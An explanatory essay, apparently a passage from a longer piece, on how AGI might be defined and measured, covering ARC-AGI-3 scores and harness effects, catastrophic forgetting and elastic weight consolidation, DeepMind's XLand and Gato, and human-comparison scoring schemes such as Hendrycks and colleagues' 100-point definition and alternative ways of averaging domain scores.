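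This rule is slightly easier than the one at launch, which compared the AI to the second-best of the ten testers and gave no credit for beating that person, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at launch and 0.50% in the later technical report.

### Results in 2026

The first models scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize also studied 160 recordings of the two models to find out what went wrong. Often a model noticed what a key did but never worked out how that was useful. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for the arcade game Breakout and played it that way.

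Sometimes a model even won a level without understanding it. In one game Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character, but the first level could still be won despite this mistake, and the model finished it in 37 moves. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

By July, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The newest results are from December 4.

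| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

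With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

The recordings partly show how Astra did it. Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to keep track of rules and unfinished plans. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stood for a planned sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms. Opus 4.7 also formed theories about its games, but Astra's were evidently right much more often.

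Measured by cost, people are still far more efficient. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's paper mentions that a measure of efficiency could also include computing, time and energy, but the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves them out.

### What the harness changes

In the standard harness, the only reasoning a model keeps is what it writes in its notes after each move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The model's weights are the same in both.

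The gap therefore seems to be mostly about memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. The standard test is a bit like playing a game in which, after each move, you forget everything except what you have just written down.

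OpenAI had already complained about this in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. It reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning. (The official 7.8% is about a fifth of that, not a third, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.)

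Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, answered that harnesses built for the benchmark are not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are. This fits his theory, because a harness that contains strategies for ARC games adds to a system's priors, while one that only preserves its memory gives it no information about the games.

An earlier experiment shows why he objects to the first kind. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model still scored 0% on another. The improvement came from human intelligence built into the harness, which didn't help with the other game. The same concern applies to the foundation's own prize competitions, where teams build systems specifically for the test. The best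 of these systems scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, which is impressive engineering but weak evidence that the system is general.

The 99.9% figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could also remember their own thoughts. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because it treats them all alike. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes results from different setups. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

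The gap also shows an ambiguity in ARC Prize's definition, where "system" could mean the model alone or the model with its harness. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should need only the standard harness. But people rely on memory for almost everything they learn, so it is hard to see why a machine should have to learn without it.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It repeated this in September, when OpenAI was presenting Astra as AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most take only minutes. The definition covers any skill a human can acquire, including many that take years and have no clear finish line, such as running a company. A system that can't learn the games as well as people do therefore falls short of the definition, unless the harness is holding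 it back, but one that can has been tested on only a small sample of human skills.

The foundation calls the difference between AI and people a moving target and plans to keep designing new tests for whatever remains. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, is supposed to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. The definition has stayed the same, so it would be unfair for critics to say that the new tests move the goalposts. But the need for new tests does mean that no ARC test can prove that a system has met the definition. At best, researchers will eventually stop finding things that people learn more efficiently than AI, and even then they may have failed to think of the right test.

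### The experience that the score leaves out

Astra may need only a few dozen moves to learn a game, but it starts with everything it absorbed in training. This is a serious objection to calling it an efficient learner, and it follows from Chollet's formula. The relevant information from training counts as experience if the "system" is the untrained network, and as priors if it is the finished model. Either way, it belongs in the denominator and lowers the result, but the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves it out.

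The foundation tries to make the games so unfamiliar that earlier knowledge hardly helps. This works less well once developers know the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could therefore have trained the model on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. The article also reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game.

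Defenders can reply that the human testers also came with prior knowledge. They were adults with decades of experience, and many had presumably played video games. Evolution had also prepared their brains, though Chollet argues that it can pass on only a modest amount of knowledge, most of which people share with other animals. So the test compares two learners with long histories without accounting for either history. Nobody knows how much of each history was relevant, but a model might have practiced on millions of ARC-style games, which no person could have done.

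Another reply is that training happens only once, so if the trained model can then learn thousands of new tasks quickly, the resources used in training matter less with each one. This is a good argument for the model's usefulness, but it changes the test to measure whether the trained model learns efficiently rather than whether the algorithm that produced it does. In the notation w = A(D), a very wasteful A could still produce weights that learn well in context.

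Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a tiny neural network with 76,000 adjustable numbers and no training before it sees a puzzle. For each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, it starts from random weights, trains only on that puzzle for about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, and then gives its answer. It solves about 20% of the puzzles. Some of its ability presumably comes from assumptions its designers built in, so its priors are not zero, but its experience is limited to the one puzzle. On the puzzles it solves, it might well score higher on Chollet's formula than a commercial model that gets almost all of them right.

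## Generality as one trained system that does many things

Researchers who look for generality in the trained system want one system that can do many things and use what it learns from one task on others, as a person does with one brain. A cook who takes up chemistry, for example, already knows something about heat and measuring. CompressARC can't use anything it learns from one puzzle on the next, and AlphaZero needs a new network for each game, so neither produces such a system, however good its learning algorithm is.

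The best argument for a single system is that many tasks need several skills at once. Jacob Andreas of MIT, in MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model misses what’s actually cool*, gives the example of a robot making tea in a kitchen it has never seen. It could learn from text how to make tea and which cabinet is likely to hold the tea bags, but it also has to see and lift the kettle. Separate programs for language, vision and movement could cooperate, but somebody would have to decide in advance what information they exchange, whereas a single network could learn this itself.

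A single system could also avoid a lot of repeated learning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should reuse what it knows about objects, physics and the effects of its actions instead of learning a new model for every environment. Reuse matters most where data is scarce. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) points out that a robotics lab that changes its hardware has to collect new data and retrain.

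Reed and colleagues also cite the brain as support. Some blind people use a device that turns a camera's picture into electrical signals on the tongue, and their visual cortex learns to interpret the signals. But because the brain has to learn to do this, the example is better evidence for a general learning algorithm than for one finished set of weights.

### Why a network forgets

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show how it happens. Suppose the error on task A is (w₁ − 2)², which depends only on w₁, and the error on task B is (w₁ + w₂ − 6)², which is zero when the weights add up to 6.

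1. The researchers train the network on A. The algorithm moves w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ where it started, say at 0. The error on A is now zero.
2. They switch to B. The weights add up to only 2, so the error on B is 16. Raising either weight reduces it equally, so the algorithm raises both by the same amount.
3. Training ends at w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 2, with no error on B.
4. The error on A has risen from 0 to 4. Nothing in the training on B measured the error on A, so the algorithm had no reason to leave w₁ alone.

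The values w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 4 would have solved both tasks. Large networks usually have many good settings for any one task, so one that also works for an earlier task probably exists, but ordinary training isn't designed to find it.

DeepMind's Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. After training on A, the algorithm estimates how important each weight was for A. It then trains on B, but instead of minimizing only the error on B, it minimizes

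error on B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)², summed over all the weights.

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after training on A, Fᵢ is its importance for A, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. Fᵢ, called the Fisher information, roughly measures how sharply the error on A rises when that weight changes. In the example it is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so only w₂ changes.

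Penalizing changes to every weight equally works less well, because it also restricts weights that the old task doesn't depend on. The table compares the methods. The equal penalty is 2 × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)² for each weight.

| How the network learns B | w₁ | w₂ | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Equal springs | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

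Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network trained to recognize handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each new task. They then had one network learn ten Atari games in sequence, with occasional returns to earlier games. Human-level play earned one point per game, the maximum. Without protection, the network's total stayed below one point because it could never play more than one game at a time. With protection it learned several, though it still did worse than ten separate networks. The researchers think the method underestimated the chance that some weights mattered. They also gave the network a few adjustable numbers specific to each game, so the games did not quite share one set of weights.

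Protecting the weights tied to old tasks makes new tasks harder to learn, because those weights are less free to change. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and found much less forgetting but slightly slower learning of new tasks.

Mixing the tasks from the start, as in the board-game example, avoids forgetting because the algorithm always measures the error on all of them. But developers then need the data for every task at once. Developers have made most of their progress toward one network by mixing tasks, so they have largely avoided the problem of forgetting without solving it.

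### XLand: millions of tasks in one world

In 2021 DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world of platforms, ramps and colored objects. Software generates each task by combining a landscape, a game and other players. Each player has a goal built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. The agent receives its goal as part of its input, so the same weights can pursue any goal. According to *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, each of the final agents trained on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

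Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the software kept only tasks where the agent clearly beat random play but could still improve. The researchers trained five generations of agents this way, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the final agent scored on every test task that a human could solve, though it had met none of them in training. Reaching the goal for one of a task's 900 time steps was enough to count, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the agent's behavior was still striking. In one test, it had to reach a high platform in a world without a ramp, which had never come up in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform, froze the slab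 in place with a gadget and walked up it. It failed at tasks that required several ramps. DeepMind concedes that such behavior often looks accidental, though it occurred consistently.

A further experiment gives better evidence that knowledge carried over. The trained agent practiced each of several new tasks for another 30 minutes, and a fresh network got the same practice. The fresh network earned an average of 9% of the maximum possible reward, and it earned nothing on most of the tasks. The trained agent averaged 39% before the extra practice and 77% after it. Skills learned on other tasks evidently helped a great deal, but all XLand tasks share the same controls and physics, so the agent started with an unusual amount of relevant knowledge.

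### Gato: 604 tasks in one network

In 2022, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network, Gato, on a much more varied set of 604 tasks, from conversation to stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato handles such different tasks by representing everything as a sequence of small units called tokens. A token can stand for a piece of a word, a patch of an image, a button press or the force on a robot's joint. Gato has 1.2 billion weights and learned to predict the next word or action in a huge collection of text and recordings of specialist programs at work. Every round of training mixed tasks from different areas. To play a game, Gato first receives part of a successful demonstration, which indicates what the task is. It then receives the current screen and predicts the next action. Software carries out the action and sends back the new screen, and Gato predicts again.

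On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato scored at least halfway between random play and the specialist it had learned from. It matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games. A network of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so on 44, so training on many kinds of tasks weakened Gato's Atari performance. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. They expected a larger version to do better because the largest of the three sizes they tried performed best. Gato's replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

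To test whether learning some tasks helped the system learn others, the researchers trained a smaller version without four of the tasks. They then trained it on a limited number of demonstrations of each omitted task and compared it with networks trained from scratch and with versions that had seen less varied data.

| New task | Did the earlier training help? |
|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart | Yes, and the full mixture of tasks helped most. Text and images alone did not help. |
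| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Yes, and the full mixture helped most. Text and images alone made the result worse. |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Yes, but other tasks in the same 3D world were enough. Text and images alone also helped. |
| Boxing on Atari | No. A fresh network seemed to do better. |

The clearest benefit was on the real robot. In Gato's original training data, the robot only put red blocks on blue ones. After training on 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time, while a network trained on those demonstrations alone succeeded once in 200 attempts. So learning some tasks helped Gato with others, but only when the tasks had enough in common.

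Gato was also bad at learning new tasks without further training. Showing it a demonstration of an unfamiliar task made little difference, perhaps because it could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time and a single image could use more than a hundred. In the notation y = f(x; w), a new task required new weights w. DeepMind's later robot agent in *RoboCat* (2023) also needed further training to learn new tasks. After training on 240 tasks, it needed 100 to 1,000 demonstrations to learn each new real-world task.

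### "The Game is Over!"

On May 14, 2022, Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, responded to an opinion piece in The Next Web by writing on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He argued that AGI would come from making models like Gato bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, with better memory and more varied data. When another researcher asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, de Freitas answered "Far still", according to Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI*.

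The Next Web compared Gato to a console that stores 600 video games, rather than one game you can play 600 ways. The comparison fits the boxing result, but it is too harsh, because practice with red and blue blocks clearly helped Gato with green ones, while having one game doesn't make a console better at running another.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected more broadly in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, arguing that the big models of the time still made bizarre errors that no healthy person would make, and that success on some problems did not guarantee success on the rest. He quoted Murray Shanahan, also of DeepMind, who saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalization. Andreas called Gato a generalist because it could do many things, but said that a general AI would have to adapt to tasks that differ from its training.

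The critics were right about Gato, but the approach has since done much better than they expected. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights, and in fewer moves than people needed. Such models also depend on step-by-step reasoning and better memory, so this doesn't prove that size alone was enough. But de Freitas had also called for better memory. Marcus wrote in Fortune (2025) that the industry had spent about half a trillion dollars on an idea he had long thought unlikely to work. He was arguing against a simpler version of the approach, in which more data and more chips would suffice.

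### From a list of tasks to an instruction

Language models also use one set of weights for many tasks, but their developers begin by training them on a single task, predicting the next word in a text, whereas Gato's developers had to assemble hundreds of tasks. Predicting the next word well requires many other abilities. A model needs geography to continue "The capital of Mongolia is" and arithmetic to continue "Seventeen times three is". To continue a French sentence followed by "In English, this means", it has to translate.

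Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions. After that, a user can specify a task in the input x, by describing it or giving a few examples, instead of having it trained into the weights w. Nobody can count such a model's tasks as Reed and colleagues counted Gato's, because users keep thinking of new ones. In-context learning also weakens the contrast between a general learner and a general product of learning, because the trained model is itself a learner.

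Some of these abilities build on one another. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that large models can translate between two languages even when their training data contains no translations between them, which a bundle of separate skills couldn't do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in Scientific American's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in these models. In people the two can be separated, since some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still do math or play chess. If he is right, a language model is in this respect more of a single system than a human brain is.

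### Did AGI arrive by 2023?

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the leading language models of 2023 were already a primitive form of AGI. They define a narrow system as one that performs a predetermined set of tasks that its engineers trained it for. Gato, with its 604 chosen tasks, would presumably still be narrow, because adding more predetermined tasks doesn't make a system general. Language models could do things that nobody had planned for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig found them general in the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input and output they handle, the languages they use and, most importantly, their ability to take on a new task from a description.

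The models also invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think these errors show that the models lacked skill, not generality. They compare the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Modern computers are far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general because its users could program it for many purposes. Musser contrasts the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate, with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. On this view, it is a mistake to wait for a flawless machine before calling one general, since people have flaws too.

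This is a good argument against treating every error as proof that a system is narrow, but generality and skill can't be completely separate. A program that answered every request with a random sentence would accept every task and be able to do none of them, so nobody would call it generally intelligent. A system covers a task only if it does the task reasonably well, so any count of the tasks it covers assumes some standard of skill.

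Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as someone can pose it in ordinary language and measure the result. This excludes physical work and anything without a clear measure of success. Even within those limits, the claim was generous in 2023, since by their own account the models could pass law and medical exams but were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors.

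The comparison with ENIAC hides this problem. A slow computer with a correct program still gets the right answer, so slowness mostly makes tasks take longer. But unreliability reduces the number of tasks a model can really do. For example, a lawyer who needs a real court case can't use one that a language model invented.

Marcus rejected the essay's conclusion within days, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). *Position* (2023) proposes levels of AGI and sets a stricter standard, describing AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Others have since sided with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which four researchers, two of them philosophers, argue that some current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

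The essay seems right that language models were the first single trained systems not limited to a list of tasks. Whether that was enough for AGI depends on how much competence the term requires, and by most standards the case is much stronger for the models of 2026 than for those of 2023.

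## AGI as a match for the breadth of human cognition

If "AGI" requires some standard of competence across some range of tasks, the obvious way to set both is to compare machines with people. In Fast Company's *'Godfather of AI' says there isn't a consensus*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly all the cognitive things they do. On this view, a system qualifies if it has no large gaps in ability that a person would not have, regardless of how it learned or how many trained models it contains.

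People are the only example of general intelligence available to study, so a list of what it requires has to start close to human abilities. These abilities also matter in practice, because people designed offices, schools and software for minds like their own, and a machine that lacks a common human ability will probably fail at some ordinary tasks. Researchers could also build on existing tests, since psychologists have been measuring human abilities for more than a century.

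### What psychologists have measured

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single factor, g, contributes to performance on all of them. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

The rest of the variation has patterns too. Suppose a thousand people try to recall digits, recall words, define words and explain proverbs. If the two recall scores correlate more closely than g predicts, and so do the two language scores, people probably have separate memory and verbal abilities. Psychologists call this method factor analysis. Decades of factor analysis led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens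 of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as finding the rule behind a series of shapes. Nearly all major individual IQ tests now draw on this theory.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which rates performance and breadth separately. At the lowest level, Emerging, a system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A Competent system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The percentiles are harder to reach than they sound because they include only people with the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who can write English.

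This definition classifies a system's breadth as either narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Learning is therefore one of many requirements, whereas for Chollet it is the whole definition.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists some of the original examples. Among narrow systems, Siri was Competent, while Deep Blue and AlphaGo were Virtuoso. The best language models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding. But across most tasks, the systems of 2024 only reached Emerging AGI, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

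The scale makes it easy to explain how a chess program can be far better than any person and still not be AGI. But breadth has only two values, so the scale can't show that one general system covers more tasks than another. "Most tasks" also has no clear meaning without a list of tasks.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Morris co-wrote, lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

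They propose to compare a system with people in three steps:

1. The system takes a wide range of tests for each faculty. The tests are private, so that developers can't train on them.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education takes the same tests, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, researchers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

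The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten should do well in many real situations. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample of people includes the full range of human ability.

The requirement about tools is hard to meet. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. But if a system looks up a historical event online, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. Giving the human participants a search engine makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

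So far this is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

### Legg's search for weak points

Legg has also described a test that doesn't depend on a fixed list. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers everything human minds can achieve, including new scientific theories and symphonies. His test for AGI would start with a large set of typical human tasks. If the system passed them all, teams of people with full access to it would then spend months looking for something it can't do.

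Legg made the same suggestion earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He conceded that a system might still have some undiscovered weakness, but he thinks it is an AGI for all practical purposes if people can't find that weakness after some effort.

This is probably the best protection against developers who train for a known test, because they can't prepare for a question that nobody has thought of yet. But the result depends on how hard the teams look. The teams also need a rule for what counts as a typical task, or one obscure failure could disqualify a system that does everything else.

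### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise definition of this kind, describing AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The team includes Kevin McGrew, a leading expert on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and Gary Marcus, who had rejected the claim that the models of 2023 were AGI.

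To measure this, they adapt the theory's broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each. A system that gets all 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the goals of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
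| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a set of flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a conversation yesterday was about | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after someone rotates it | 0 | 4 |
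| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's scores varied widely within some domains, which the totals don't show. It got full marks for recognizing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgment. In memory retrieval, it got 4 of the 6 points for quickly producing ideas and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts.

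Hendrycks and colleagues' website still lists only these two models, so there is no official score for a newer one. Some of GPT-5's scores clearly no longer reflect what newer models can do. GPT-5 got half marks for working out hidden rules, but GPT-5.5 later scored 85% on the rule-finding puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. GPT-5 also got no marks for adapting to a rule it had to infer from feedback, and GPT-6 Astra has since managed something similar in the games of ARC-AGI-3. But reasoning is only one domain, and a perfect 10 in it would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60.

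The researchers expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* reports that they saw hearing, for example, as mainly a matter of companies' priorities. But they thought long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough, because these models don't keep learning after training.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is a choice. It makes speed, which includes moving a mouse pointer and comparing numbers quickly, count as much as reasoning. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties and want to measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

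### May strengths make up for gaps?

GPT-5's 57% is an arithmetic mean, the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. A point is worth the same in every domain, so a strength in one can fully make up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean is stricter still, and the strictest rule is to use only the lowest score.

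The table shows what happens to GPT-5's result if its long-term memory storage improves slightly and nothing else changes.

| Way of combining the scores | Storage 0/10 | Storage 1/10 | Storage 2/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 52% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 37% | 45% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The first point of storage hardly changes GPT-5's score under the arithmetic mean, but under the geometric mean it raises the score from zero to almost halfway, and the second point then adds only about 3%. Neither result seems right. A model that remembers a tenth of what it should is surely better than one that remembers nothing, but it is hard to believe that this improvement accounts for half the distance to AGI.

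Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with the critics of averaging. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and they warn that a system with an overall score of 90% but no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. So they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total. They describe how developers use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses, for instance by putting huge amounts of text into its working memory because it can't store anything permanently. This takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that last days or weeks.

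But under a strict weakest-link rule, a deaf adult would score close to zero overall because they would score close to zero for auditory processing. Deaf people are obviously generally intelligent. They read, sign and use their other abilities to do most of what hearing people do, so strengths can evidently make up for some gaps.

How far strengths in some areas can make up for weaknesses in others depends on the task. A model that checks proofs loses little if it forgets each one afterward, but a model that manages a project for six months can't make up for forgetting last month's decisions by being better at calculus. A formula based only on the ten scores can't distinguish between these cases.

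Researchers have nevertheless proposed alternatives to the simple average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of means,

AGIₚ = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where sᵢ is the score in domain i and p controls how far strengths may offset gaps. With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. Fourati does not pick one value but averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

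The method at least makes the assumption about offsetting explicit, but a single gap still lowers the score sharply. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get less than 40%. Fourati also replaces each zero with an arbitrary tiny positive number so that the formula still works, and the choice of number affects the result. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if its zero for storage is replaced with one millionth of a full score, and about 31% if it is replaced with one thousandth.

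Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 57% to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were 10% and 18% for two versions. This is weak evidence, since percentages on different tests aren't necessarily comparable. GPT-5.5's later score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 makes it weaker, because no system without long-term storage could get anywhere near 85% on Fourati's measure, however good it was at puzzles.

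*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses minimum scores instead of averages. For each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, it takes the system's worst result on any set of tests, and the system must pass a threshold in every family to reach a given level. Modest thresholds would allow weaknesses but not the complete lack of an ability. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and a deaf person would fail any threshold for hearing.

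The choice of mean doesn't affect the definition itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system AGI only at 100%, and each of these means reaches 100% only if all ten scores are perfect. The choice matters for claims about how close a system is to AGI, or if people use a lower threshold. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, gave ZDNet Korea a forecast for a score of 95%. A system could score 95% with half the points for long-term storage if it were perfect at everything else.

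### Generality apart from capability

All these scores mix two questions: how difficult the tasks are that a system can do, and how evenly its successes are spread. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues separate them. They order tasks by difficulty, h, and record the share of tasks that a system solves at each difficulty, ψ(h). Its capability Ψ is the area under that curve. To measure generality, they first calculate the average difficulty H of the tasks it solved, and then

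spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)), and generality = 1 / spread.

A system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has zero spread and the highest possible generality, however low its limit is. The following invented cases use a difficulty scale from 0 to 10.

| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Highest possible |
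| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder | 2 | 0 | Highest possible |

The first two systems are equally capable, but the second has unexplained failures on easy tasks. It might be excellent at mathematics and hopeless with pictures. The third can do any simple task but nothing difficult, so it is completely general but not very capable. Early language models have been described as general but unskilled in this way. That would require reliable success on all the easy tasks, which models that made simple arithmetic mistakes didn't have.

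Once there is a scale of difficulty, the measure needs no comparison with other systems or people, but the scale itself can be based on human performance. If "difficult" means that few people can do a task, a model that proves theorems and misreads clocks will look much less general than a person. On a scale based on how much computation each task takes, the same model's abilities might look more even. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues accept either kind of scale, so choosing one still means deciding whether to measure machines against people.

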